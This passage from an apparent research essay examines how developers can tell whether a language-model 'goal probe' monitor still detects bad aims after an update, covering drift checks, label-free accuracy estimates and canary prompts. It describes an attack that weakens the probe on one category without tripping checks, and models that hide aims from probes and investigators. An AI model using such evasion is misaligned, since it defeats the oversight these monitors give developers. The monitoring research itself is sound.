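The AUROC rule, which uses Duan's criteria (a fall of at least 0.05 or a final value below 0.70), flagged only two cases. The third row comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which responds to any difference between two distributions. It detected nearly all the damage but also flagged almost half of the harmless changes.

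The estimate has no clear advantage over counting how many stored prompts reach the threshold. Counting relies on very few prompts, since only about ten in 1,000 reach a 1% threshold. The estimate uses all 1,000 but assumes their scores are normally distributed, and in most of the main tests the top scores were higher than a normal distribution predicts. The check also did badly on one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it caught one of about three layers damaged in the update from base to instruct.

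Of these checks, only the AUROC rule uses harmful prompts, so the others can't measure how many the probe misses. Shire and Kim showed how an attacker could exploit this. They played a supplier who trains an update to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompt while leaving everything else almost unchanged. For one of the three categories they tried, three of five attempts cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering the estimated-rate check or the AUROC rule. The AUROC rule missed these attempts, despite using labelled harmful prompts, because lower scores in one category hardly changed the overall ranking.

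A language model might change in a similar way without an attacker if it acquired a bad goal in one kind of task. A developer who scored only tasks known to be harmless would see nothing unusual.

### Measuring how far the activity has moved

Engineers of cursor implants have a more general check, which compares current brain activity with activity from a reference period. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* proposes one such method, MINDFUL, which measures how far the recorded activity has moved from the reference and needs no information about where the user wants the cursor to go. The researchers tested it on two people with tetraplegia who used fixed decoders, one over 142 days and the other over 28.

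The distance correlated with changes in how well the participants controlled the cursor, with r = 0.93 for one and 0.72 for the other. A straight line through the data would account for 86% and 52% of the variation in their performance, respectively (r²). The researchers suggest using the distance to infer performance during use and to decide when to recalibrate.

However, an engineer needs some sessions with known error rates to convert a distance into an error rate. Cursor tasks provide these because the software can detect whether the cursor reaches the target. A developer could measure how far a language model's activations have moved, but couldn't convert that distance into an error rate without known error rates for the goal probe.

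Distances can also be a poor guide to how much an update affects a probe. A probe with w = (1, 0) reads only the first activation, so an update that adds 5 to the second activation on every prompt moves the activations a long way without changing any score. But a small movement along the probe's direction can push many prompts over the threshold. Shire and Kim found a case like this with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts and equals 1 when the arrangements match. Between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, it was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the false-positive rate more than tripled.

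MINDFUL probably benefits from cursor users doing much the same thing every day, so a change in neural activity usually means a change in the recordings. A developer could imitate this by running the same prompts through both checkpoints. Even then, the distance would rise if the model's aims had changed and the probe was still measuring them correctly.

### Confidence and disagreement

Other methods estimate accuracy directly. Most come from image classification, where a developer has labelled photographs of one kind and unlabelled photographs of another, and the classifier stays fixed while the images change. Similarly, a frozen probe takes the model's activations as input, so updating the model changes the probe's input.

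*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which assumes that a classifier's confidence keeps roughly the same relation to its errors when the data distribution changes.

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on old labelled examples.
2. Find the confidence level t at which the share of those examples below t equals the error rate.
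3. On new unlabelled examples, estimate the error rate as the share whose confidence is below t.

If a probe is wrong on 100 of 1,000 old examples, the threshold t is set so that the probe's confidence falls below t on 100 of them. If its confidence then falls below t on 250 of 1,000 new examples, its estimated accuracy on those is 75%. The examples below t don't have to be the ones the probe gets wrong, as long as the number below t matches the number of errors.

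Another method trains two classifiers on the same data with different random choices and uses their rate of disagreement as the estimated error rate. The estimate is correct only if the classifiers' errors overlap by a particular amount. Suppose each classifier is wrong on 10% of examples and the question is yes-or-no. The two disagree on 10% of examples only if they share half of their errors. They would disagree on 18% if their errors were independent, and on none if their errors were identical.

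Garg and colleagues compared these methods with averaging the classifier's confidence. The figures below are each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points, after the classifier's confidence was adjusted to match its accuracy on the old data.

| Change in the data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected or drawn images | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
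| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its error was much larger when the classifier was tested on subtypes absent from its training data. A new kind of bad aim would also be a new subtype. Suppose an update gives a model a bad aim on 100 of 1,000 tasks where it previously had none, and the aim does not change the activations that the probe uses. The probe still classifies those tasks as harmless with the same confidence, so ATC gives the same estimate as before, although accuracy has fallen by about 10 percentage points.

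ATC can also set the alarm at the wrong level even when it ranks the cases well. In Shire and Kim's test, it flagged fewer than half of the damaged cases, but it ranked damaged cases above undamaged ones slightly more often than G did (AUROC 0.965 versus 0.952).

Disagreement between classifiers may be more useful for raising an alarm than for estimating accuracy. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) replace a classifier's last layer with a distribution from which they can draw many plausible, slightly different classifiers. On each batch of familiar data, they record the highest rate at which any drawn classifier disagrees with the main one. They raise an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones. This is meant to ignore changes in the data that leave the drawn classifiers in agreement,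 since those changes are less likely to cause errors.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their method detects harmful changes and avoids flagging harmless ones, given certain assumptions about how the data and the true labels change. A developer could apply this to a goal probe by drawing many probes that fit the old labels about equally well and checking whether they disagree after an update. If they do, at least some of them are wrong on the new checkpoint. But they could still agree if they had all learned from the old labels to detect evasive wording rather than goals.

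### Three probes with independent errors

With three probes instead of two, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree. This requires their errors to be independent, meaning that whether one probe is right has no bearing on whether another is. Call the accuracies of two probes a and b. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right, with probability ab, and when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Adding these and rearranging gives

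(2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1

Suppose three probes with accuracies a, b and c give the following results on unlabelled tasks.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.74 | (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.66 | (2a − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.32 |
| Second and third | 0.62 | (2b − 1)(2c − 1) = 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last leaves

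(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2a − 1 = 0.8 and a = 0.9. Then 2b − 1 = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which gives b = 0.8, and 2c − 1 = 0.32/0.8 = 0.4, which gives c = 0.7. The developer has calculated all three accuracies without using any labels.

The square root could also be −0.8, in which case the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Reversing every reading of every probe leaves the agreements unchanged, so the developer has to assume that the probes are better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it would have been wrong for Jayabahu's reversed probe.

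Independence is the much stronger assumption. Suppose three probes are each 0.7 accurate and make identical errors. They always agree, so each product is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the estimated accuracy of each is 1.0. Partial overlap also inflates the estimate substantially. If the three probes give identical readings on half of the tasks and have independent errors on the rest, the agreement is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.79. Each product is then 0.58, and the estimated accuracy is (1 + √0.58)/2 = 0.88 instead of 0.7.

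Goal probes fitted to the same labels are likely to share errors. A developer could reduce this overlap by combining an activation probe with a judge that reads the model's reasoning and a test of the model's actions. A model that hides its aim well might still mislead all three on the same tasks.

A high accuracy estimate also doesn't show that probes can detect rare bad aims. If 1% of tasks involve a bad aim and three probes never flag anything, they agree on every task and the formula gives an accuracy of 1.0. That is close to their true accuracy of 0.99, but they catch none of the bad aims.

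### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Garg and colleagues prove that every method needs assumptions of this sort. Even a developer who knows everything about the old data, and everything about the new data except the labels, can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the change determines the probability of each label for each new input. Estimating accuracy in general is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

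This is plausible because a method that could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels would also let a developer recover the labels. The developer could reverse one classifier's answers on a small group of tasks and check whether its accuracy rose. A rise would show that most of the original answers for that group were wrong. The developer could then repeat this for every group.

An example shows how much the assumption can matter. Suppose the old model had a bad aim on 200 of 1,000 tasks. The probe flagged 160 of those and 40 of the other 800, so its accuracy was 92%. After the model is updated, the probe flags 500 of the same 1,000 tasks.

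| What the update left unchanged | Bad aims | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share flagged among bad tasks and among harmless ones | 600 | 120 | 20 | 86% |
| The share of bad tasks among flagged and among unflagged ones | 425 | 25 | 100 | 87.5% |
| The model's aims, and the readings on bad tasks | 200 | 40 | 340 | 62% |

All three rows have 500 flags. In the top row the model has acquired many new bad aims, while in the bottom row it has acquired none and the probe has drifted. Keeping the flagged share fixed would be a sensible repair only in the bottom row.

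Statisticians call the top row label shift and the middle row covariate shift. Either assumption is enough to calculate the accuracy, but the two give different answers. Garg and colleagues show that even the full distribution of inputs may not be enough to tell which assumption holds. In their example, the old inputs form two overlapping bell curves and the new inputs form the same curves in different proportions. Both assumptions fit the new data perfectly but give different error rates for every classifier, so no method can estimate accuracy correctly under both.

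*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift*, a 2026 anonymous submission cited by Shire and Kim, has a counterpart result for the scores of probes that predict when a vision-language model will make an error. It reports that post-training mostly shifts all the scores together, and that re-centring them on unlabelled inputs works when the shift is the same for all of them. But it also shows that no correction calculated from unlabelled scores alone can turn them into accurate probabilities for every update. The table above illustrates why, since a correction based only on the scores has to treat all three rows alike.

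Some estimates are still useful despite these results. G works because the developer knows that a harmless prompt stays harmless, information the unlabelled scores don't contain. For a goal probe, someone has to supply equally reliable information about the model's aims.

### Adding a few trusted labels

Even a few trusted labels change the problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a small number of true labels with many cheap ones from another model. The cheap labels may be biased, and the true labels are used to measure and remove that bias. In its simplest form the estimate is

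error rate = C_new + (E_trusted − C_trusted)

C_new is the error rate on the unlabelled examples, measured against the cheap labels. E_trusted and C_trusted are the error rates on the trusted examples, measured against the true labels and the cheap labels respectively.

Suppose a language-model judge labels 1,500 new transcripts, and the probe disagrees with it on 4%. On 100 other transcripts with true labels, the probe disagrees with the judge on 5 and is wrong on 9. The estimated error rate is 4% + (9% − 5%) = 8%. This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, provided that the 100 transcripts are a random sample of the same traffic. A good judge makes it more precise than an estimate from the 100 true labels alone. The full method also multiplies both rates of disagreement with the judge (4% and 5%) by a weight, which it lowers when those disagreements predict the probe's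 true errors poorly.

Zhang and colleagues monitor a classifier over time by calculating a lower bound on its average error since deployment and an upper bound on its original error. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set by the developer, however the data change. The method does not guarantee how quickly it will detect a real increase in error.

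In the experiments, each time step brought one example with a true label and 15 without. On noisy images, the true error crossed the permitted level at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm during the test. When a language model answered increasingly hard questions, the error crossed the level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor that used only true labels did so at about 530.

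The model-generated labels therefore saved 30 or 40 true labels out of several hundred, a modest gain. The gain depends on the quality of the labelling model. In the question-answering test, the alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and step 509 with a small Qwen model. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found no gain when it used language-model judges to help estimate workers' ratings of AI responses. The estimates typically varied as much as those from human labels alone, and the confidence intervals were wider for every number of labels tested.

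The choice of which examples get true labels also matters. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem. Probes trained on English still ranked many problems correctly in other languages, but the same score could mean a different success rate in each. Spreading the same number of labels across the languages brought the scores closer to the true rates. This is a reason to spread a goal probe's trusted labels across coding, research, advice and other kinds of work.

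### Trusted labels for goals

Assigned aims are the easiest trusted labels to get. A developer could keep a private set of prompts that tell the model to conceal something and check after each update that the probe still flags them. Shire and Kim tested a similar check, called a canary, against their attack on one category at a time. They held back 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category and raised an alarm if detection fell too far in any category. At the stronger attack setting, the canary caught all eight cases in which the probe had lost a category, including three that the other checks had missed. However, they designed the canary after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to get around it. Its estimates of the loss were also rough, with only five of nine within a factor of 1.5 of the true value.

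A canary can show that a probe has stopped detecting assigned aims, but not how often the probe misses the model's own aims. Models with implanted traits can also serve as test items, with the same limitation. The labels from both don't come from a random sample of the model's ordinary tasks, so the guarantee for the combined estimate doesn't apply to them.

To meet that condition, a developer would have to choose ordinary tasks at random, including ones the probe did not flag, and investigate each thoroughly. Investigators could read the model's reasoning, compare its report with its actions, and rerun the task with signs that nobody was checking. This could produce a fairly reliable label for a coding agent that may have tampered with a test. But if the model is holding back an aim, the investigation might find nothing, and the developer would record the task as harmless.

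Errors of that kind directly bias the estimate in favour of a probe that detects only open misconduct, as refitting on behaviour labels did. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

When bad aims are rare, estimating how many the probe misses takes many labels, even if every label is correct. Suppose investigators examine 300 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and correctly find no bad aims. If 1% of unflagged tasks involved one, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. They can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 100 missed aims among 10,000 unflagged tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 investigations. A developer could examine more of the tasks that score just below the threshold and correct for the oversampling. This would help if missed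 aims tend to score fairly high, but not if the probe scores them like harmless tasks.
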